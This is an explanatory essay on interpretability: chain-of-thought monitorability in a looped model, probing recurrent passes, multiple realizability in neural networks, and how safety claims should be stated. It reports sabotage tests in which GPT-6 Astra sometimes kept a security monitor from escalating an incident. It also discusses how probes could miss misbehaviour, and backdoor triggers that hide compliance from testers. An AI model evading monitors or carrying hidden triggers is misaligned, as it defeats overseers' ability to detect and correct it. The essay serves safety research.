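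The 30.9-minute figure is less certain. The UK institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* first estimated 2.5 hours from a broader set of 31 benchmarks, but Astra scored nearly perfectly on ten of them, and the set had too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some two-hour tasks, and that the data support only a figure above 8 minutes. The same benchmarks gave 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5, so Astra is a large improvement by any of these estimates. As Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, such figures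 describe how much a model could do unseen and are not evidence that it hides anything.

### Did looping cause the decline?

OpenAI wrote in September that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's better control of its chain of thought. This control increased especially during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards good answers. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the overall decline in monitorability to greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

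The company's later research supports the first statement better than the second. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on November 10 with Korbak and Pachocki among its authors, distinguishes the ability to control a chain of thought from the ability to reason without one. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. Better prediction of ordinary text improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do "some architectural changes", which the summary does not name. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), published on December 5, collects further evidence that models which predict text better can do more without a chain of thought. So some of the decline would probably have happened without looping.

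Subramani finds "intelligence" an unsatisfying explanation, because some mechanism must let Astra take more hidden steps. He wrote 24 questions, most of which require several facts in sequence, and asked both models to answer immediately. One question was about an element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain capital city's airport is named after that inventor. The table shows how accuracy changed as the question identified the city less directly.

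| How the question identifies the city | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| By its position on a named river | 70 | 0 |
| As above, but naming only another city on the river | 62 | 4 |
| As above, but describing that other city as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani made up many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. Looping could explain its advantage. Suppose a model stores facts about airports in its early layers but works out which city the question means only in its late layers. By then, an ordinary transformer has passed the layers it needs, whereas a looped model can use them again on the next pass. No one outside OpenAI can test this explanation on Astra, and the two models also differ in other ways. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without looping.

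Pachocki's factor of two also matters, because even a small increase in depth could considerably extend what a model can do unseen. The forum essay mentions experiments on open models in which about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could complete without writing. If extra passes worked as well as extra layers, doubling the depth would let a model complete tasks about six times as long. According to the essay, the 1.3 figure is uncertain, and extra passes will probably help less than new layers because they reuse the same weights.

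### Can researchers read the intermediate passes?

In a looped model, unlike an ordinary transformer, researchers can stop after any pass i and apply the closing layers to the state sᵢ to get a prediction. If the predictions from successive passes formed readable steps, a monitor could use them in place of some of the missing text.

Studies of Huginn disagree about how readable these states are. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (2025), Wenquan Lu and colleagues gave it arithmetic problems. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 step by step, a model should first arrive at 7 and later at 14. The researchers tracked how highly each pass ranked the intermediate and final results, and found only limited evidence of this sequence. How readable the states were also depended heavily on the decoding method and the layer of the repeated block. Extra passes improved Huginn's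 answers only slightly, and it remained far behind models that write out their steps.

*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour BlueDot Impact research project, used similar methods but had more positive results. It found that the states were sometimes interpretable and showed Huginn gradually correcting a wrong answer. In the comments on the forum essay, a member of another short project also reported readable states in Huginn. A different commenter decoded Ouro, which can run a varying number of passes, and found that more than 95 percent of tokens were the same after every pass. Many of the changes affected only the wording.

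These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate guesses at the answer from steps in the calculation. A model trained to stop after different numbers of passes has to keep its state ready to produce an answer, so we should expect an early pass to decode to a plausible guess. For (3 + 4) × 2, that guess might be 12 on one pass and 14 on the next. This shows that the model changed its answer but not how it got there, whereas a 7 would reveal part of the calculation. Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results like the 7, while the more positive reports mostly describe guesses that change between passes.

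A monitor could still use the guesses to pick out the few tokens where the answer changed between passes and examine those more closely. But each pass gives only a word or so per token, much less than a written explanation. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* also suggests that looping can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, which a method that decodes states into words would probably miss. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained Astra with a varying number of passes, so outsiders cannot assume that Astra's intermediate states would decode as well as Ouro's.

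### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The most complete account of hidden multi-step reasoning in a recurrent model comes from small networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks have convolutions and an LSTM-style memory but no attention heads. They run three layers three times before each move and carry their state from one move to the next, so they have both kinds of recurrence.

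*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, a 2024 study by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, trained linear probes to predict the network's future moves from its state. Changing the state along the probes' directions changed the moves that followed. The network also solved more levels when it was given extra passes before moving. In difficult positions, it sometimes moved in circles first, which gave it more passes before it had to commit to a plan.

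Thomas Bush and colleagues decoded the plan in more detail in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would push a box off it. Together, the predictions mapped the intended route, and the researchers could watch it develop over successive passes. When they wrote a different route into the state, the player tended to follow it.

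Later in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues described part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some channels of the state each represent a direction, and a high value at a square means the network plans to push a box on that square in that direction. On each pass, the convolutions extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.

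This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because the researchers read the plan, changed it and explained how some of the weights build it. But plans are unusually easy to study in Sokoban. Each square of the board has its own place in the network's state, so the researchers knew where to look, and they could check every prediction against the moves. The network is also small, with only about 1.3 million parameters. A language model's plan could be about anything, and no one knows in advance where in its activations to find it.

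### Monitoring a looped model

Monitors that read only the chain of thought are the most vulnerable to looping, because they depend on the model needing to write out its reasoning. Giving a monitor access to the model's actions as well makes up for much of the loss. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that had access to both its reasoning and its actions, although it sometimes kept the company's production system from rating an incident as urgent enough to page the security team. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

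Probes can still work in principle, because every pass produces a vector that a probe can read. A developer would have to decide which passes to monitor, and a probe trained on one pass may not work on another if the layer has a different role there. Monitoring every pass also creates more chances for a false alarm. If 16 probes each wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless tokens, and their errors were independent, about 15 percent of harmless tokens would trigger at least one probe. The errors on neighbouring passes would probably overlap, so the real figure should be lower, but the developer would still need to set the threshold for all the passes together.

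The adjustable number of passes that Greenblatt describes is a problem for probes as well. If a developer trains probes on a model that makes four passes and later lets it make 16, no one has tested the probes on the last 12. The first four passes may look normal while the decision to misbehave forms on the tenth.

None of the work on Huginn or Ouro described here tested probes for deception or harmful intent, and outside researchers cannot examine Astra's activations. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought.

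## Can different networks realize the same function?

Transformers and state-space models can do the same task with different parts. For example, to join a key to its value, a transformer uses an attention head and Mamba uses a short convolution. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether cases like this involve one function with two realizers or two functions that only look alike. They were discussing minds and brains, but their tests also work for neural networks.

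### Pain, money and cash registers

Some philosophers once held that every type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were one brain state, all these animals would have to share it, and so would any robot or Martian that could feel pain. Putnam thought this was almost certainly false. The argument runs:

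1. Different physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If different physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

This argument supported functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to distress, crying out and nursing the wound.

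Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics. Every payment is a physical event, but people can pay with coins, cheques or changes to a bank's database. To translate a law about money into physics, we would need a long list, joined by "or", of everything that can serve as money. Fodor argued that such a list is very unlikely to correspond to a natural kind in physics or to appear in any physical law.

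The neuroscientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of explanation. At the computational level, a cash register adds prices, because addition has the properties we expect of a bill, such as giving the same total whatever order the items are in. At the algorithmic level, it might store decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, it does this with metal wheels or transistors. A child with a pencil can use the same algorithm with a different implementation, and a register that works in binary computes the same sums with a different algorithm.

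Evidence about one level can mislead us about another. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the methods of neuroscience to study a simulated computer chip. Removing certain transistors stopped the game *Donkey Kong* but not another game. These transistors only performed general operations that *Donkey Kong* happened to use, though an analyst might have mistaken them for "Donkey Kong transistors".

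Physical hardware is usually the least interesting level for comparing neural networks, because the same trained model can run on different chips. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) treats functional accounts of networks as "mechanism sketches" that deliberately leave out physical details. It is harder to determine whether two networks share an algorithm, and whether they carry it out with the same kinds of components.

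### Objections from grain, relevance and jade

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that mental states appear to have many realizers because philosophers describe the states coarsely and brains finely. Philosophers count a human and an octopus in pain as being in the same state, but they count small differences in anatomy as different realizers. Human and octopus pain probably differ too if we describe both pain and brains finely, and the brains have much in common if we describe both coarsely. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which works because the two species process visual information in similar ways.

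Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro object that many supposed cases of multiple realization involve no relevant difference between the systems. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realizations of a corkscrew, because the choice of metal plays no part in how they remove corks. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they count two systems as different realizations only if the systems perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and those differences help explain the shared function. Camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects pass this test. Researchers also rewired the brains of ferrets to send visual input to the hearing area, but this case fails the test. The rewired ferrets could see, but worse than normal ones, so the rewiring explains a difference in their vision rather than a shared ability.

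Shapiro had earlier posed a dilemma about systems that realize the same function. If two of them share most of the properties that matter, they are not really different realizers. If they share few, hardly any interesting laws will hold for both, and we might learn only, for example, that all mousetraps can catch mice.

Jaegwon Kim made a similar point in 1992 using jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist found that a thousand pieces of jade all cracked at a certain pressure, but every piece was jadeite, the result would give little reason to expect the same of nephrite. Kim argued that a mental state with several physical realizers has the same problem. Each instance has only the causal powers of its own realizer, so evidence from one kind of realizer need not extend to another. He concluded that science should explain such states separately for each type of physical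 structure.

### How defenders reply

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) use artificial networks to answer Bechtel and Mundale's objection to multiple realizability. A coarse description of brain areas may cover both humans and monkeys, but it can cover an artificial network only if each area is defined purely by what it does. An area defined this way is itself a functional kind that can have many realizers, so the objection moves multiple realizability down a level without removing it.

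McGrath and Russin also accept that multiple realizability prevents us from identifying a mental state with any single mechanism, but they deny that it means studying mechanisms tells us nothing about the mind. Both sides had tended to conflate these two claims. McGrath and Russin compare a scientist to someone trying to work out the rules of chess by watching a game. The pieces could be plastic or coconuts, so no physical property defines a pawn. But if the front row has eight identical pieces, that is a good clue that they all move in the same way. Similarly, a circuit in one network can be evidence about a function that other networks implement differently.

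Other defenders think Polger and Shapiro's test is too strict. Ken Aizawa points to cases where a change in one component exactly cancels a change in another, so the parts differ but the function stays the same. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the test would probably exclude many living systems that keep working despite changes to their parts.

Kim's warning does not apply to every property with several realizers. Temperature in a gas depends on the energy of its moving molecules, but a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can also have a temperature. The laws of thermodynamics apply to both. We therefore have to check case by case which findings extend from one realizer to another.

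Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, takes a middle position. A function limits what can realize it, and a complex function does so more than a simple one. For example, if a function includes speed, mechanisms that are too slow can't realize it. Cao doubts that anything very different from a brain could do everything a brain does, but is more open to different mechanisms realizing narrow abilities under restricted conditions. Most circuit studies test narrow abilities, which is where we should most expect to find several realizers.

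### The clock and the pizza

Small networks that learn modular addition are a well-studied test case. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks represented each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing.

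In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers a and b. It then gives each possible answer c a score:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when c is the correct sum. Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply parts of the two vectors, which attention makes possible.

In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4, and the midpoints of all pairs with that sum lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on:

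pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two points move towards opposite sides of the circle. For 1 and 7 on the dial, the midpoint is the centre, so every answer scores zero. Networks that use this algorithm avoid mistakes by combining several circles with different spacings.

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was held constant. They measured how similarly a score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The similarity was 99 percent with constant attention, as expected for the pizza algorithm, and 33 percent in the ordinary transformer. When the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. This network got 32.8 percent of sums right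 with only its main circle and 91.4 percent with three circles, while the ordinary transformer got every sum right with three.

Zhong and colleagues then mixed learned and constant attention in different proportions. Networks with more learned attention tended towards the clock algorithm, and those with less tended towards the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched to the clock. The researchers also report that different starting weights can lead to different algorithms, but this experiment mainly shows the effect of changing the attention mix and network width.

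Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both as versions of one general strategy based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose we want a number below 91 and know that it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows down the answer, though only approximately, and several circles together identify it.

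Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice. They grouped the first-layer neurons that work with the same circle and examined each group's combined activity before the layer's nonlinear step. This activity formed a flat disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, even in a "clock" network downloaded from Zhong's project. Across hundreds of networks, the neurons responded most strongly to nearly the same pairs of numbers whether attention was learned or constant.

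Whether the networks match depends on what we compare, because the same paper also contains evidence of a difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated Zhong's test of how scores respond to the two inputs, then measured the distance between the distributions of results for each type of network, where 0 means identical distributions. The distance between learned and constant attention was 0.78, more than half the largest distance between any two designs they tested. They also found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks carry an extra signal that depends on the sum of the two numbers.

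| What we compare | Learned and constant attention | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Zhong and colleagues |
| General strategy | Same | McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of first-layer activity | Nearly the same | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Response to small changes in each input | Different | Zhong and colleagues; Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |

The dispute illustrates Bechtel and Mundale's point about grain. If the function is only to give the right answer, the networks perform it equally well. If it includes how strongly a network favours that answer for each pair of numbers, the networks differ, and Polger and Shapiro could deny that they perform the same function.

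The argument also leaves out many networks. Only 34 percent of Zhong's one-layer transformers had the circular arrangement, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust finding across studies of modular addition. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Their methods may be better candidates for truly different algorithms than the clock and the pizza.

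### Several pathways in one network

The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a mental state might have several realizers even within one person's brain at a single moment. Something similar can happen in a language model. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed single attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts. Another attention layer then often contributed more to the answer, making up for part of the loss. This happened even though the developers had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and could teach it to compensate.

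Self-repair does not prove that the model has a second mechanism that realizes the same function. The study also found late MLP layers that suppress the model's top prediction. If an earlier layer contributes less to that prediction, these layers may suppress it less, so it can recover without a second lookup of the fact. The recovery may also be only partial, like the rewired ferrets' sight. The hybrid Qwen3.5-9B is a stronger case, because two later attention layers fully restored its answers after researchers removed its Address block.

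Researchers may find several explanations for one network even without removing anything. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical functions. The network for XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit.

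Researchers first looked for circuits, or parts of a network, that could compute XOR on their own, and found many that did so perfectly. They then tried to assign a logical step, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit. Several incompatible assignments fitted the same circuit equally well.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched its steps. One way to compute XOR is:

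(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on the XOR network by copying neuron activity from one run into another. For example, the network outputs true when A is true and B is false. If certain neurons represent the step "A AND B", copying in their activity from a run where both inputs are true should change the output to false. An algorithm gets a perfect score if every such swap has the predicted effect. Both algorithms got perfect scores, each at several different places in the network.

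These results combine two separate problems. One is that the network may contain two realizers of one function, such as two circuits that can each compute XOR. The other is that two algorithms may fit the same neurons, leaving it unclear which one the network uses. Philosophers who discuss multiple realizability usually assume that we know what each mechanism does, but in this experiment even perfect scores did not establish that. The networks were extremely small, and tests on larger ones might rule out more explanations, but nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model.

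Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it, adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence to agree. Under the first option, two incompatible explanations may both be acceptable.

### Different architectures and the choice of level

The ability to repeat an earlier pattern is the best candidate for multiple realization across architectures. Some models do this with attention heads and others with convolutions. These mechanisms work differently, and each explains how its model repeats the pattern, so the case seems to pass Polger and Shapiro's test.

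Mamba and a transformer can realize the same function only if we describe the function fairly coarsely. If the function includes recalling an item from a very long text, Mamba may do worse than a transformer because its state has a fixed size.

Kim's warning was partly right here. Mamba used the same two steps as the transformer, joining related tokens and then looking one up, but the information was in a different location. Temperature is a good comparison for the shared steps, and jade for the difference in location.

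The study of refusal in Falcon-Mamba found that a rotation could carry a transformer's refusal direction over to the state-space model. If this reflects a shared arrangement of harmful and harmless requests, the two models may have the same realizer of refusal at the level of representations and differ only in the components that produce them. An identity theorist could then identify refusal with that arrangement. But McGrath and Russin could reply, as before, that attention and recurrence are two realizers of the arrangement itself. The transplant of an Address block from Qwen3.5 into Granite 4.0 raises the same question, because it worked only after researchers had fitted maps between the two models' vectors.

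Researchers can get either answer by choosing a convenient level of description. Almost any two networks differ when described in enough detail, even two of the same design from separate training runs, while any two with the same outputs are alike when described coarsely enough. To make the question testable, researchers have to specify the function, the range of inputs and the level of description before they compare the networks.

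## Should safety claims describe functions or mechanisms?

A developer who says that a model refuses dangerous requests may be reporting how the model behaved in tests, describing an internal function that leads to refusals, or naming the components that perform this function. These three kinds of claim differ in what they imply about untested requests, and in whether they still make sense after the developer replaces attention layers with recurrent ones.

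### One claim in three forms

| Form | Example | What it implies about untested requests | After a change of architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural record | The model refused all 2,000 harmful requests in a test | Nothing, unless they resemble the tested ones | Developers can rerun the test, but the old score describes only the old model |
| Functional claim | An internal estimate of harm governs refusal | The model will refuse any request it estimates to be harmful | Still makes sense, but needs new evidence |
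| Mechanistic claim | Two attention heads compute the estimate, and a later layer turns it into a refusal | The model will refuse any request that makes those heads respond | No longer applies if the heads are gone |

A behavioural record supports predictions only with an assumption about how the test requests were sampled. If the 2,000 requests were a random sample of the harmful requests that users send, a perfect score would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent. At that rate, the model could still answer about 1,500 of every million harmful requests. The calculation does not apply to attackers, who search for requests that the test missed.

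The functional claim has two parts, because the model must recognise harm and then act on what it recognises:

share of harmful requests answered = (share missed × share of those answered) + (share recognised × share of those answered)

Suppose a model fails to recognise 2 percent of harmful requests and answers all of those. If it also answers 1 percent of the harmful requests it does recognise, it answers about 3 percent of harmful requests in total. Either recognition or refusal can fail on its own. Codestral-Mamba, for example, could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but did not act on the difference.

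An internal signal must do more than correlate with harm to count as an estimate of it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for calling a pattern of activations a representation. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction meets the first two, since it carried information about harm and the model refused less often without it. A researcher could test the third by copying the signal into the model's activations while it processes a request for a cake recipe, then checking whether the model treats the request as harmful.

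A mechanistic claim can help us predict failures that no test has found. If an analyst discovers that the two heads respond only to the English names of weapons, we should expect failures on requests in Finnish before anyone tries one. The functional claim does not support this prediction, because it does not describe how the model forms its estimate.

### Does mechanistic safety work assume too much stability?

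Some AI safety researchers argue that mechanistic claims are a poor foundation for safety because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's methods to keep working as the systems become more capable. The second is that knowing this structure allows reliable predictions about safety. If both were true, researchers could find the structures behind dangerous behaviour, then train models without them or intervene on them directly.

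These researchers call the environment that implements a system its "substrate", which in Marr's terms includes both the algorithm and the hardware. They point out that knowledge of one substrate may be of little use on another. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can in principle run any computer program, but understanding how a complex program runs on the grid would hardly help anyone debug the same program on a laptop.

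They describe several ways in which the two assumptions could fail:

- **New designs.** People could adopt a different architecture, or AI systems could invent one that people barely understand. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the circuit were essential even though they had no connection to the path from input to output, because the design exploited electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components.
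- **New surroundings.** Suppose a developer trains probes to detect a model's goals, then gives the model an external memory. Part of a goal could now be in that memory, where the probes cannot read it.
- **Self-modification.** A system could change its own structure faster than people can study it.
- **Divided work.** Several models could share a harmful task so that each part looks harmless.

Their evidence includes experiments in which monitors that read a model's activations stopped detecting harmful behaviour even though the behaviour stayed the same. They also cite self-repair after ablation, and conclude that a network can produce the same behaviour through many internal patterns. They call the resulting danger "substrate-flexible risk".

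Existing methods have worked on recurrent models, which contradicts the strong version of this argument, that a new architecture makes them useless. Researchers have unrolled recurrent layers into attention-like tables, found an induction circuit in Mamba by activation patching, and transferred a refusal direction from Llama to Falcon-Mamba. The Game of Life comparison also exaggerates how much the architectures differ, since transformers and Mamba models both learn to predict the same kinds of text and build up their predictions in a residual stream.

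A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. Many of the tools had to be adapted, and some failed without warning, as the first activation oracle for a hybrid did. Adapting them also takes time. Circuit tracing has not yet been extended to the recurrent layers of full-size hybrids, so a developer who switched to such a model today would have to give up any mechanistic claims about those layers.

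The assumption about stable structure matters less for a claim about one finished model, because its weights stay the same until the developer changes them. The claim still depends on being able to reliably predict the model's behaviour in new situations from its structure.

Functional claims have a similar problem. If a model can represent harm through many internal patterns, a probe for its harm estimate may detect only some of them. Evidence from one model may also not apply to another, as Kim warned with the example of jade. A claim supported by tests on a transformer could be true of a recurrent successor in short conversations but false in long ones.

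### Why passing the same tests is not enough

Suppose two models refuse every harmful request in a test, but someone has secretly trained the second to comply whenever a request contains a certain 12-digit number. A tester who added random 12-digit numbers to a million requests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the trigger. Researchers have trained models with much broader triggers, such as the one whose hidden goal appeared only with business customers.

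Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety in high-stakes uses requires some knowledge of how a system works as a whole, because nobody can test every input. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers could make CLIP classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label with the word "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing could not have predicted this. The researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones. The same weakness would be dangerous in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

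Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw this distinction more formally. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The explanation "refuse all harmful requests" could match the outputs of both models in the test, but it would leave out the second model's check for the secret number.

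However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a chosen set of inputs. If none of those inputs contains the secret number, a single explanation could match both models at every layer, because the route from the number to compliance might never become active. Circuit methods that rely on ablation and patching have the same limitation, since they trace what a model does on particular texts. A mechanistic claim that covers only the tested inputs therefore offers much less protection than the word "mechanism" implies. To find the extra route, an analyst would have to study the weights themselves or account for everything that can influence the decision to refuse.

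Kästner and Crook's main case study comes closer to the required level of detail. In it, Chris Olah and colleagues studied how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters across five layers, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. The early layers detect simple lines, and later ones combine these into curves. The researchers then built their own version by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because the handmade version would probably have failed if the explanation had been wrong. But detecting curves is far simpler than judging whether a request is harmful.

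They accept that such work is slow and expensive, but suggest that some of it may transfer between systems. One reason is that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should arrive at similar solutions. The retrieval steps shared by transformers and Mamba partly support this. Their other reason, that developers were converging on similar architectures, has weakened since 2024 as hybrids have spread.

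A complete account of a model might still not cover the product people use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic explanations describe a model, whereas harm comes from a whole system, which may include tools, memory and other models. They also note that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for, so a guarantee about a critical system needs more precision than a rough attempt at steering.

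### The case against full mechanistic accounts

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should not expect to explain large models component by component. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. Large AI models are also complex systems, so the commentary recommends starting from patterns across many neurons.

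It also argues that an explanation short enough to be useful would leave out too much. An advanced model's weights can take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything important, the model probably would not need to be so large. Compression also removes unusual cases first, and these are often the dangerous ones.

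The commentary's other evidence is the field's record:

- Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an input mattered to a model. One popular method produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds of sentences.
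- Google DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The parts they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

This record justifies doubts about a complete account of a large model, but it is weaker evidence against narrower accounts. Kästner and Crook would probably not count saliency maps as mechanistic explanations, because highlighting an important input does not show how the model uses it. A claim about refusal also has to compress only the parts of the model that affect refusal.

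The compression argument also applies to functional claims. "An internal estimate of harm governs refusal" is much shorter than a circuit diagram, so it leaves out even more of the unusual cases. The methods that AI Frontiers prefers, which read and alter patterns across many neurons, can also mislead. For example, a probe can detect a signal that the model does not use.

For most purposes, a safety claim should describe the function and cite the mechanism as part of the evidence. A developer could claim that a harm estimate controls whether the model refuses a request in English and Chinese conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, and then show which components compute the estimate in the current model. If the next model has different components, the developer can make the same claim but needs new evidence for it. The functional claim is not enough when the main danger is a rare trigger, because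 the developer also needs evidence that nothing else can override the estimate.

### What does it mean for a network to implement a function?

A functional claim needs a definition of when a network performs the function. Causal abstraction defines this by treating the function as an algorithm with named intermediate steps, and requiring that changing a step has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Méloux and colleagues used this idea in their tests on tiny XOR networks.

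A common example is a task with four objects. The answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this is:

left = (first object equals second)

right = (third object equals fourth)

answer = (left equals right)

For the input A A B C, left is true and right is false, so the answer is false. For D E F F, left is false and right is true, so the answer is also false. If we run the algorithm on A A B C but replace the value of left with the one from D E F F, both left and right are false, so the answer changes to true.

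If a network implements this algorithm, some part of its activations should represent left. Copying that part from the D E F F run into the A A B C run should also change the network's answer to true. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and calculate:

interchange accuracy = (swaps where the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps)

The network may not store left in a few separate neurons, so researchers first translate its activations h into new coordinates with a reversible map φ. They swap the coordinates that stand for left, and then translate back:

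1. Compute z = φ(h) for both runs.
2. Replace the "left" entries of the first z with those of the second.
3. Compute h′ = φ⁻¹(z) and let the network continue from h′.

The definition allows any reversible φ, but most studies use a linear one. That choice assumes the network stores each variable along its own directions.

### How a flexible map can make the claim empty

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on φ, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof assumes four conditions that are roughly true of many real networks. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may give two different inputs identical activations. Every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible answer. The network must have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

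The reason is that a sufficiently complicated φ can identify the exact input, since each input leaves different activations. It can then compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and map to activations that make the network give that answer. The network passes the test even if it never computes left or right itself.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice by training a small network on the four-object task and using three kinds of map. The table gives the results for the algorithm above and for a version that computes only *left* as a separate step.

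| Type of map | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (individual neurons) | Each variable has its own neurons | Usually the lowest accuracy |
| Linear | Each variable has its own directions | Much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones |
| Non-linear | Variables can have almost any form | Nearly perfect in every layer |

With a linear map, the variables seemed easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the last. With a non-linear map, this difference disappeared. The most complicated maps also achieved more than 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights.

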